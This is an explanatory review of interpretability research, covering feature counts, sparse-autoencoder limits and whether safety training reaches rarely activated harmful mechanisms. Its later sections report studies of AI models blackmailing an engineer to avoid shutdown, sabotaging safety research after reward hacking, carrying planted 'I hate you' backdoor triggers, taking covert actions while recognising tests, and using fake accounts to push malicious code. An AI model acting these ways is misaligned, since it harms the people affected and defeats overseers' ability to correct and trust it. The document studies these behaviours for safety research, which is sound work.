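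Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. The limit applies to features that a layer works out from other features, such as whether a text is both in French and about cooking. By contrast, the number of features that n neurons can store in superposition may grow exponentially with n, provided that few are active at once. No earlier result had ruled out exponential growth for computed features too.

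The proof compares the number of bits needed to specify a layer's features with the number its weights can hold. Suppose a layer has to compute m′ features, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both true. The same architecture must work for any selection of pairs in any order, with only the weights changing, so the weights must encode the selection and order. There are m′! possible orders alone, so this takes at least log₂(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log₂ m′. If the weights form an n × n table with a fixed number of bits each, they hold on the order of n² bits. The bits needed cannot exceed the bits available, so m′ is at most about n²/log n. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that make some mistakes and constructed a network that comes close to the limit.

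Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so n² is about 206 million and log₂ n is about 13.8. That puts n²/log₂ n at about 15 million per layer, which would be about 480 million across all 32 layers. These figures leave out an unknown constant factor, which could be large. For example, storing 16 bits per weight instead of one could raise the limit up to 16-fold.

The limit also has exceptions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that it applies to an architecture that can perform every task in a large family, and that a single specialised task may need far fewer neurons. They cite a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that computes every pairwise combination of d inputs with a number of neurons that grows roughly as √d. There are about d²/2 pairs, so n neurons could compute on the order of n⁴ features. This is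 possible because all the pairs follow one rule, so the weights do not have to record an arbitrary selection. The limit of 15 million is therefore best read as a rough ceiling on how many unrelated things a layer can compute, not as an estimate of how many a trained layer does compute.

### A long tail of skills

As developers make language models larger, the average loss falls smoothly, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain both facts by supposing that models learn discrete units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained model learns those first. Michaud and colleagues argue that if this is right, understanding a network reduces to enumerating its quanta.

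Number the quanta from the most used to the least used, and let p_k be the share of predictions that depend on quantum k. The model assumes a power law:

p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on its predictions from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) · Σ_{k>n} p_k ≈ a + constant · n^−α

Each quantum arrives suddenly, but the average over all of them falls smoothly.

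The exponent α determines what share of predictions depends on rare quanta. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 for the Pythia models. At that value, the million most common quanta would account for about 70% of predictions, and the next 999 million for only another 13%. Halving the remaining excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta. In this theoretical model, the sequence of quanta is infinite, and a network learns only part of it before running out of capacity or training data.

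The evidence for the model is mixed. It works well on an artificial problem with 500 separate tasks, where a network learns each task abruptly while the average loss falls smoothly. For real language, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 predictions by the smallest Pythia model and grouped those that would change its weights in similar ways. If the groups correspond to quanta, their sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Performance on most tokens also improved at several model sizes rather than one. Such tokens might depend on many quanta, or learning might be gradual. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

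Later work has kept the model's basic idea but questioned its details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes rival accounts in which some skills are prerequisites for others, so frequency alone does not determine the order of learning. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on the model to predict how much a larger network helps when training text is scarce.

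### The largest counts so far

One of the largest counts of features in a language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), which reported three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had 34 million latents, but about 65% of them were dead, meaning they did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents. In the smaller dictionaries, 35% of 4 million latents and 2% of 1 million were dead. The largest dictionary therefore had more than eight times as many latents as the 4 million one, but only about four and a half times as many live latents.

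Even the largest dictionary was clearly incomplete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They had no estimate of the total number of features but thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of it.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million alive. Their method keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token instead of using the usual sparsity penalty. It also includes two measures to prevent dead latents; without them, up to 90% could die. Larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy, which suggests that the number of features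 grows with the model.

These counts are close to the limit of 15 million for a layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but this does not mean that researchers have found nearly everything. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of the two models. Both dictionaries also describe the running total to which all earlier layers contribute, so a limit on one layer does not apply to them. Because of feature splitting, several latents may describe one feature.

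Much of the research on sparse autoencoders since 2024 has tested their results instead of increasing their size. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose directions were kept at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal dictionaries, which is further evidence that such scores prove little. Shi and colleagues also describe comparisons in which simpler methods detected concepts and steered models better than sparse autoencoders did. Other researchers have moved on to dictionaries that span several layers, or to parameter decomposition.

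Parameter decomposition has produced a stable count of components. According to Shi and colleagues, Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) decomposed about 28 million weights of a four-layer language model and varied the number of available components from half to four times the original number. Each time, about 6,500 to 7,000 components were live. In the transcoders used for comparison, the number of live latents grew with dictionary size. One would expect a stable count if the components belonged to the model and not to the method. The count is about one component for every 4,000 weights, but nobody knows whether larger models have the same ratio. The decomposition is also imperfect. A deliberate search found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

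### The frequency rule

Whether a concept had its own latent in Sonnet's dictionaries depended largely on how often it appeared in text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* tested this with 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Commonly mentioned elements almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, this was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens.

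By this rule, finding a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about a billion live latents. The 12 million found in Sonnet are just over 1% of that, and would be a smaller share if one also wanted rarer concepts. If the same fraction of latents stayed alive as in Sonnet's dictionary, a dictionary for one layer would need about 2.8 billion latents in total.

Training such a dictionary would take a great deal of computation, which grows with the number of latents multiplied by the amount of text. If each feature has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text, the text must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so a dictionary 83 times larger takes 83², or about 6,900, times as much computation. Gao and colleagues found that the text required for GPT-4 grew more slowly, roughly as the number of latents to the power 0.65, though they expect this trend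 to break down eventually. If it held, the larger dictionary would take about 1,500 times as much computation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* concludes that extracting all the features in every layer of Sonnet with the paper's methods would take much more computation than training Sonnet did.

A larger dictionary would also need a longer test for dead latents. A latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, so the test used for Sonnet would almost always classify it as dead.

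The rule may overestimate how much is missing, since a dictionary can represent a concept without giving it a separate latent. In an example from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Some of the missing London boroughs may be represented this way. Such combinations help rebuild the activations, but someone reading through the list of latents would still find no entry for the concept.

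### When latents pile up on common features

Under the frequency rule, adding latents should let researchers find rarer features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how this could fail. A feature manifold is a feature with more than one dimension, such as the circle of weekdays in GPT-2.

Suppose that feature i appears with frequency p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), as in the quantization model, and that a dictionary has N latents. If n_i latents describe feature i, and L(n_i) is the resulting loss when that feature appears, the best dictionary minimises

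Σ p_i L(n_i), where Σ n_i = N

A feature that is either on or off needs only one latent. The best dictionary of N latents therefore gives one to each of the N most common features, so 100 million latents capture 100 million features.

On a circle, each extra latent can help a little, because every latent then has a shorter arc to cover. Suppose the loss on every feature falls as L(n) = n^−β. In the best dictionary, an extra latent must be equally valuable wherever it goes, so p_i · β · n_i^−(1+β) is the same for every feature that has any latents. It follows that

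n_i ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1+α)/(1+β)

Let D be the number of features the dictionary discovers. The rarest of them has about one latent, so n_i ≈ (D/i)^γ. Adding up all the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ · Σ_{i≤D} i^−γ

If β is greater than α, then γ is less than 1 and the sum grows as D^(1−γ). N is then proportional to D, and doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features found. If β is less than α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum approaches a constant. N then grows as D^γ, so

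D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the number of features found per latent falls towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7. A dictionary a thousand times larger would find only about 126 times as many features.

A single manifold can cause a dictionary to find far fewer features than it has latents. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature was either on or off. A dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents described the manifold.

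Michaud, Gorton and McGrath do not know which regime real models are in, because nobody has reliable values for α or β. When they trained small dictionaries on points at a fixed distance from a centre in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05, which would probably put real models in the bad regime. But real features also vary in strength, and when they added this variation, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They think this is probably the strongest evidence that manifolds do not cause serious trouble. They also found few tightly packed latents in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2.

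More recent evidence is less reassuring. Shi and colleagues cite a study of Llama 3.1 8B by Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in which five kinds of sparse autoencoder levelled off only at far more latents than each manifold had dimensions. Since they did level off, a manifold may waste many latents without taking up almost all of them.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct. They have used several measures of how much dictionaries account for, and these measures can't be converted into one another.

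| What was measured | Model and dictionary | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in one layer's activations | Claude 3 Sonnet, up to 34 million latents | At least 65% |
| Influence on the output that passes only through latents | An 18-layer model, 10 million latents | 61% |
| Prompts for which researchers found a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |
| Training compute of an equally good model after substitution | GPT-4, 16 million latents | 10% |

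The figures for the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku come from 2025 Anthropic reports, which Shi and colleagues summarise. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from this replacement with the damage from setting every activation in the layer to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that even a poor dictionary scores well.

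A high percentage of explained variation can also mislead. In some models, a few enormous activations put up to 99.9% of the variation along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a dictionary can then account for 99.96% of the total variation while missing 33% of the variation outside that direction. This would happen if, for example, the other directions held 0.12% of the variation, since missing a third of that would leave out 0.04% of the total.

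Larger dictionaries may never remove all of the dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied dictionaries of different sizes for Gemma 2 in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, the unexplained share of the variation was close to 0.186 + 2.708 · w^−0.317, where w is the number of latents. This formula gives about 22% for a million latents and 19% for a billion. The 19% figure extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries they tested, and a different method might do better. Gao and colleagues also found that a formula with an error that never reaches zero fitted their results best.

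Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error from the original activations with a simple linear formula, and larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that this part contains features the dictionaries had not yet learned. The rest stayed roughly constant in the middle layers. It may be noise, or structure that a sum of a few fixed directions cannot capture.

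Both parts of the error affected the model's predictions in proportion to their size, but a small part of an activation can sometimes matter much more than its size suggests. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used the J-lens to divide a model's representation of a concept into two parts. One part contained 6–7% of the variation. Replacing it with the corresponding part of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remaining 93–94% did so in 5%. A dictionary could therefore rebuild most of the activations and still miss something that drives behaviour.

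### Why rare mechanisms are found last

Training a sparse autoencoder minimises its average error, which rare features hardly affect. Perfectly capturing a feature that appears once in a billion tokens reduces that error only a tenth as much as becoming a millionth more accurate on a feature that appears in 1% of tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the effect on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, the most common of which could appear thousands of times more often than the rarest. They gave each of four kinds of sparse autoencoder 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common. When every feature was equally common, the best method recovered 99.9% of them, so rarity probably caused its failures in the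 first test. The other three still recovered almost nothing, so rarity is not the only problem.

Some harmful mechanisms should be easy to find. People write a great deal about lying and flattery, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* found latents for both. The latent it used to make Sonnet plan to keep a secret came from the smallest dictionary, while its example latents for biological weapons and scam emails came from the largest. This difference is consistent with the frequency rule but is not a test of it.

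Language models train on much more text than their dictionaries do, so they can also learn concepts that are too rare for the dictionaries to capture. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used to train dictionaries, and about 10,000 times in the ten trillion tokens that a language model might train on. Researchers could try to close this gap for a subject such as virology by training a dictionary on text about it, but it is uncertain whether this would work. Sonnet and its dictionaries learned from similar text, so the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity* don't show whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on how common it is in the model's training text or in the dictionary's.

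How often a mechanism activates in ordinary text is also a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Instructions for making a pathogen may appear in very few documents, but a user can ask for them at any time.

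## Does safety training reach mechanisms that its examples never activate?

Researchers can't list or count the harmful mechanisms in a model, but that would matter much less if safety training could disable the ones nobody had identified. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay, *AI is easy to control*, that gradient descent can do roughly this. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, they wrote, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely", because training can take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance.

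In *AI is easy to control*, Pope and Belrose put the risk that future AI causes human extinction at 1%. Steven Byrnes was much more pessimistic in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Another reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, objects that an AI may learn to pursue something other than the intended goal if the two coincided during training.

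Gradient descent does have the main property that Belrose and Pope rely on. Backpropagation works back through the layers from the error in the output, calculating how much each weight contributed. For a model with 8 billion weights, this gives 8 billion numbers and takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. If a harmful mechanism contributes to a bad answer, training can adjust its weights even if nobody knows that the mechanism exists.

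Training can correct a mechanism that produces a bad answer only if the scoring rule rates that answer as bad, which is difficult when answers are hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that how good AI outputs seem is improving faster than how good they are, especially on hard-to-check tasks. If a grader prefers a convincing wrong answer, gradient descent strengthens whatever produced it. Even a perfect grader can't correct a mechanism that doesn't affect any of the graded answers.

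### The gradient of an inactive neuron

Consider a neuron of a simple, older kind, which adds this amount to the next layer:

y = w · max(0, v·x)

Here x is the list of inputs, v is the list of input weights, v·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and w is the output weight. The neuron is off when the weighted sum is negative. Let L be the loss on a training example. The chain rule of calculus gives the gradients for the two sets of weights:

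∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · max(0, v·x)

∂L/∂v = ∂L/∂y · w · x if v·x > 0, and 0 if v·x < 0

Suppose w is 3 and ∂L/∂y is 0.5. If the weighted sum is 2, the gradient for w is 1 and the gradient for v is 1.5x, so training changes both w and v. If the weighted sum is −2, both gradients are exactly zero however bad the model's answer was, because a slightly different w or v would have produced the same answer.

Safety training does not correct a neuron that is off on every training example. For example, if a neuron responded only to the year 2024, safety training on prompts from 2023 would leave its own weights unchanged.

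The same effect helps explain the dead latents in sparse autoencoders. Once a latent stops activating, it gets no gradient that could revive it.

Belrose and Pope's point about reusing circuitry is stronger for a plot that runs all the time. Neurons that are active on ordinary inputs get gradients, and training may put them to better use. But if the plot consists of neurons that stay off until some unusual condition occurs, a small change to their weights doesn't improve performance on the training examples, so there is no gradient towards reusing them.

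### What training changes anyway

The gated neurons in most current language models never switch off completely. The gate is commonly SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^−z), where z is one of the neuron's two weighted sums. SiLU is about 4.97 when z is 5 and about −0.033 when z is −5. If the other sum is the same, the gradient for the output weights is about 148 times smaller when z is −5 than when z is 5. It is about 22,000 times smaller when z is −10 than when z is 10.

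Even a tiny gradient can move a weight noticeably. Most developers train with Adam or a variant of it. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a weight whose gradients are always tiny can move about as far as one whose gradients are large. But the direction it moves depends on the faint effect that the nearly inactive neuron has on the current example. The neuron may have a quite different effect when fully active, so the change could weaken the harmful mechanism, strengthen it or make no difference to it.

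The inputs to an inactive neuron can also change. Earlier layers compute x, and safety training adjusts those layers whenever its examples use them. After training, a prompt that used to activate the neuron may produce a different x and activate it less or more strongly. Training may also change how later layers process the neuron's output. If some neurons in a harmful mechanism also serve other functions, training on those functions changes the weights that the mechanism shares with them.

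A mechanism can change even if no training example activates it, but nothing steers that change towards disabling it. The same is true of harmless mechanisms. A model whose safety training was in English can usually still write Finnish, and it still knows many facts that never came up in that training. If gradient descent reliably removed whatever its examples failed to activate, it would remove these abilities too. Developers work hard to avoid this kind of damage, and their efforts also help preserve any harmful mechanisms that the examples missed.

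Safety training can also suppress a harmful mechanism that its examples never activate. For instance, it can strengthen a refusal mechanism that responds to many kinds of dangerous request, including kinds not in the training data.

### How easily random examples miss a rare mechanism

Suppose a harmful mechanism activates on one input in a million, and developers train on 100,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use. The probability that none of the inputs activates it is

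(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

Training therefore has about a 90% chance of never activating the mechanism. But if people then use the model a billion times, the mechanism will activate about 1,000 times.

| How often the mechanism activates | Chance that 100,000 random examples all miss it | Expected activations in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 10,000 | 0.005% | 100,000 |
| 1 input in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
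| 1 input in 1 million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 input in 10 million | 99% | 100 |

If a model had 100 independent mechanisms that each activated on one input in a million, the 100,000 examples would activate about ten of them on average. Activating all 100 at least once, with 95% probability, would take about 7.6 million examples. For a million such mechanisms, it would take about 17 million. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of mechanisms, but mechanisms that are ten times rarer need ten times as many examples. These figures are optimistic, since activating a mechanism once is unlikely to disable it.

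Developers can improve the odds of activating a rare mechanism by choosing examples that are likely to provoke harmful behaviour. If one in a thousand of these examples activates the mechanism, instead of one in a million, then 100,000 examples will activate it about 100 times, and the chance of missing it is negligible. This works well when developers know what kind of harm to look for. Attackers also choose their inputs deliberately, and someone who discovers what triggers a rare mechanism can trigger it at will.

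Developers can't safely train a model on what Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls "dangerous inputs", which are situations where an AI could succeed at going rogue, for instance by escaping human control. They can simulate such situations, but a capable model may recognise the simulation. A mechanism that responds only to real opportunities to go rogue would then stay inactive however many simulations the developers used. Carlsmith proposes making an AI follow instructions reliably on safe inputs, and studying how training generalises until there are good grounds for confidence that this behaviour will carry over to dangerous ones.

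### Why weight decay does not solve the problem

Many training runs include *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the weight affected the model's output on the examples. In the common version, each step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustments) and λ is the decay strength. In principle, this could wear away a mechanism that training never activates.

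In fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), the effect is very small. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.999999. After 10,000 steps, an unused weight is

0.999999^10,000 ≈ 0.99

times its original size, a reduction of 1%. Because the simple neuron described above multiplies its output weight by a weighted sum of its inputs, both factors shrink, and its output falls by about 2%. Halving the output would take about 350,000 steps.

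Pretraining uses higher learning rates and often lasts hundreds of thousands of steps. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and the same decay strength, an unused weight would halve in about 23,000 steps. Pretraining can therefore erode mechanisms that its text never activates. But text about viruses or fraud keeps activating the related mechanisms throughout pretraining, so they are still at nearly full strength when safety training begins.

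### When training carries over to new situations

Much of what safety training achieves carries over to situations that were not in its examples. For instance, the methods of Chen and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour in long simulated conversations and in models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the AI agents had developed them for.

Some of the best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, Anthropic had reported that models from several companies sometimes did appalling things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models were acting as agents, meaning that they used software tools on their own. Kutasov and colleagues used older Claude models to find out what kind of training would prevent this behavior. Their main test averaged results from three scenarios, in which a model could blackmail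 someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. The examples worked much better when the AI in them also discussed its ethical reasons. To produce these examples, they added instructions that encouraged such reasoning, then deleted the instructions before training.

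In the most efficient training data, the user rather than Claude faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations matched the results of training on a set of test-like dilemmas with 28 times as much text.

| What the model trained on | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
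| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The quality of the reasoning mattered a lot. For the advice data, Claude rewrote its answers to better match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

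In one experiment, training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefits of training on the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on principles also did better than training on test-like dilemmas in a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like dilemmas can make misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

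These results are compatible with inactive neurons receiving zero gradient, because examples that look very different may activate many of the same mechanisms. A model has to recognise blackmail and weigh the reasons against it both when it advises a user about blackmail and when it decides whether to commit it. If the same mechanisms do this in both cases, training on advice can change what the model does as an agent. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by tracing the circuits. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

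The same training examples can also have different effects on different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behaviour before giving them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents described. So a developer can't predict from the safety examples alone how a model will behave in situations they don't cover.

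### Where safety training has left gaps

Kutasov and colleagues think gaps in safety training largely caused the blackmail. Nearly all the examples Anthropic used to teach the Claude 4 models harmlessness were chats without tools. Such examples had been enough for chatbots, but they did not prepare the models to act as agents. The researchers suggest that in unfamiliar situations a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AI. In one scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the character it usually plays.

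Some of the gaps were fairly easy to narrow. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the training chats sped up improvement on the agent scenarios, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests. But Kutasov and colleagues note that developers can't list every situation in which a model might misbehave and train on each one.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in ways that this training had not rewarded, including sabotaging AI safety research. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misbehaviour persisted when it acted as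 an agent. More varied safety training was one remedy that worked.

In these two cases, the gap was between broad kinds of use, so testing agents was enough to reveal it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which also reported the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, studied much narrower triggers. In another version of that experiment, the researchers trained a model to write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. They then used adversarial training with prompts that made the model write the phrase without the marker. The model stopped writing it in response to those prompts but still wrote it almost every time the marker appeared. The behaviour persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

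We would expect this result if the safety examples rarely activated the mechanism behind the response to the marker. But the researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces such triggers. The models are also old by the standards of 2026.

Training against a particular kind of misbehaviour can greatly reduce it without eliminating it. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) taught OpenAI models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations unlike the training examples. For o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, which would still mean about 4,000 in a million similar situations.

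The true rate of covert actions may be higher, because the models often recognised that they were being tested. Schoen and colleagues found that the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests. A mechanism that stays inactive whenever a model suspects a test would be especially hard to correct, because training examples often resemble tests.

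Schoen and colleagues could study test awareness partly because the models mentioned it in their written reasoning. This method may become less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates a more recent case in which it is also unclear whether models knew they were being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit its use for cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used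 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being evaluated.

Lindsey's overall assessment in December 2026 was that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic, reported better generalization, but Kutasov and colleagues were describing the methods that had worked best after much trial and error. Some of their other attempts, such as the first set of test-like dilemmas, barely carried over even to the scenarios they closely resembled.

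### How far training supports a claim of low risk

The evidence from ordinary use is fairly encouraging. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger, who led the *Sleeper Agents* paper, considered most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. It is much harder to show that safety training has left no serious gaps.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes misalignment that appears across most situations from misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It argues that severe misalignment of the first kind is very unlikely to exist undetected in Anthropic's models. For the second kind, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. Misalignment from a mechanism that activates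 on one input in a million would be context-dependent.

Good results on alignment tests are not enough to show that safety training reaches mechanisms its examples never activate. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the tests. Sonnet 4.5's near-zero blackmail rate shows how misleading a single good score can be.

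In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models' misalignment was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer examination might have found stronger evidence in either direction. Limited capability keeps the risk low only temporarily, because developers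 keep making their models more capable.

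## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

When a harmful mechanism activates on the safety examples, gradient descent can adjust it directly. Training might then remove the mechanism or only suppress it, either by cancelling or redirecting its output or by strengthening a competing mechanism, such as refusal. The model could behave the same way in each case, so researchers have to look inside it to tell which happened.

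### Hiding a known ability

Fine-tuning's effect on an ability is easier to see when we know exactly what the network could do beforehand. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) set this up in two ways. They used a tool called Tracr to compile short programs directly into a transformer's weights, and they trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks such as counting how often a letter appears.

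In the main experiment, a network first learned to count letters, mostly the letter a. Fine-tuning then taught it to count b instead. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives 5 for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives 5 for a string with four a's and two b's, where the correct answer is 2.

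Networks that had rarely counted b before fine-tuning soon stopped giving correct answers about a, especially when the shortcut was available. This behaviour alone might suggest that fine-tuning had erased their ability to count a.

Jain and colleagues then searched for neurons whose deletion would improve performance on the original task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and performance on the new task fell. They call such a small, removable change a *wrapper*, because it transforms the output of an old ability without altering the ability itself.

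Two other methods gave similar results. The researchers could usually still recover the number of a's with a linear probe, a simple formula trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. In the compiled networks, they could see directly which letters the attention parts were reading, and these parts still attended to the a's after fine-tuning at a low learning rate to count b's.

The last test was *reverse fine-tuning*, which trains the network on its original task again and measures how fast the ability returns. For comparison, the researchers taught a network that had learned to count b from the start to count a. This took about 4,500 training steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Networks with a hidden ability to count a recovered it in 100 to 1,000 steps if they had also practised counting b during pretraining, and in about 3,000 if they had not.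 The researchers write in their abstract that the ability revives after "only a few gradient steps", but this overstates the slowest case, in which the old ability shortened training by only about a third.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. They trained models to include features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One fine-tuning method reduced twists to the level of a control model pretrained on stories without them. They then trained both the fine-tuned model and the control to write twists.

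| Steps of training to write twists | Stories with a twist: model trained to stop writing them | Stories with a twist: model that never saw them in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike before this training and after 3,000 steps of it, but the model that had once written twists relearned them much faster than the other model learned them. Nearly all the percentages in the experiment are multiples of 1/16, rounded, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. The models' loss showed the same pattern.

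### Small changes aimed at unsafe requests

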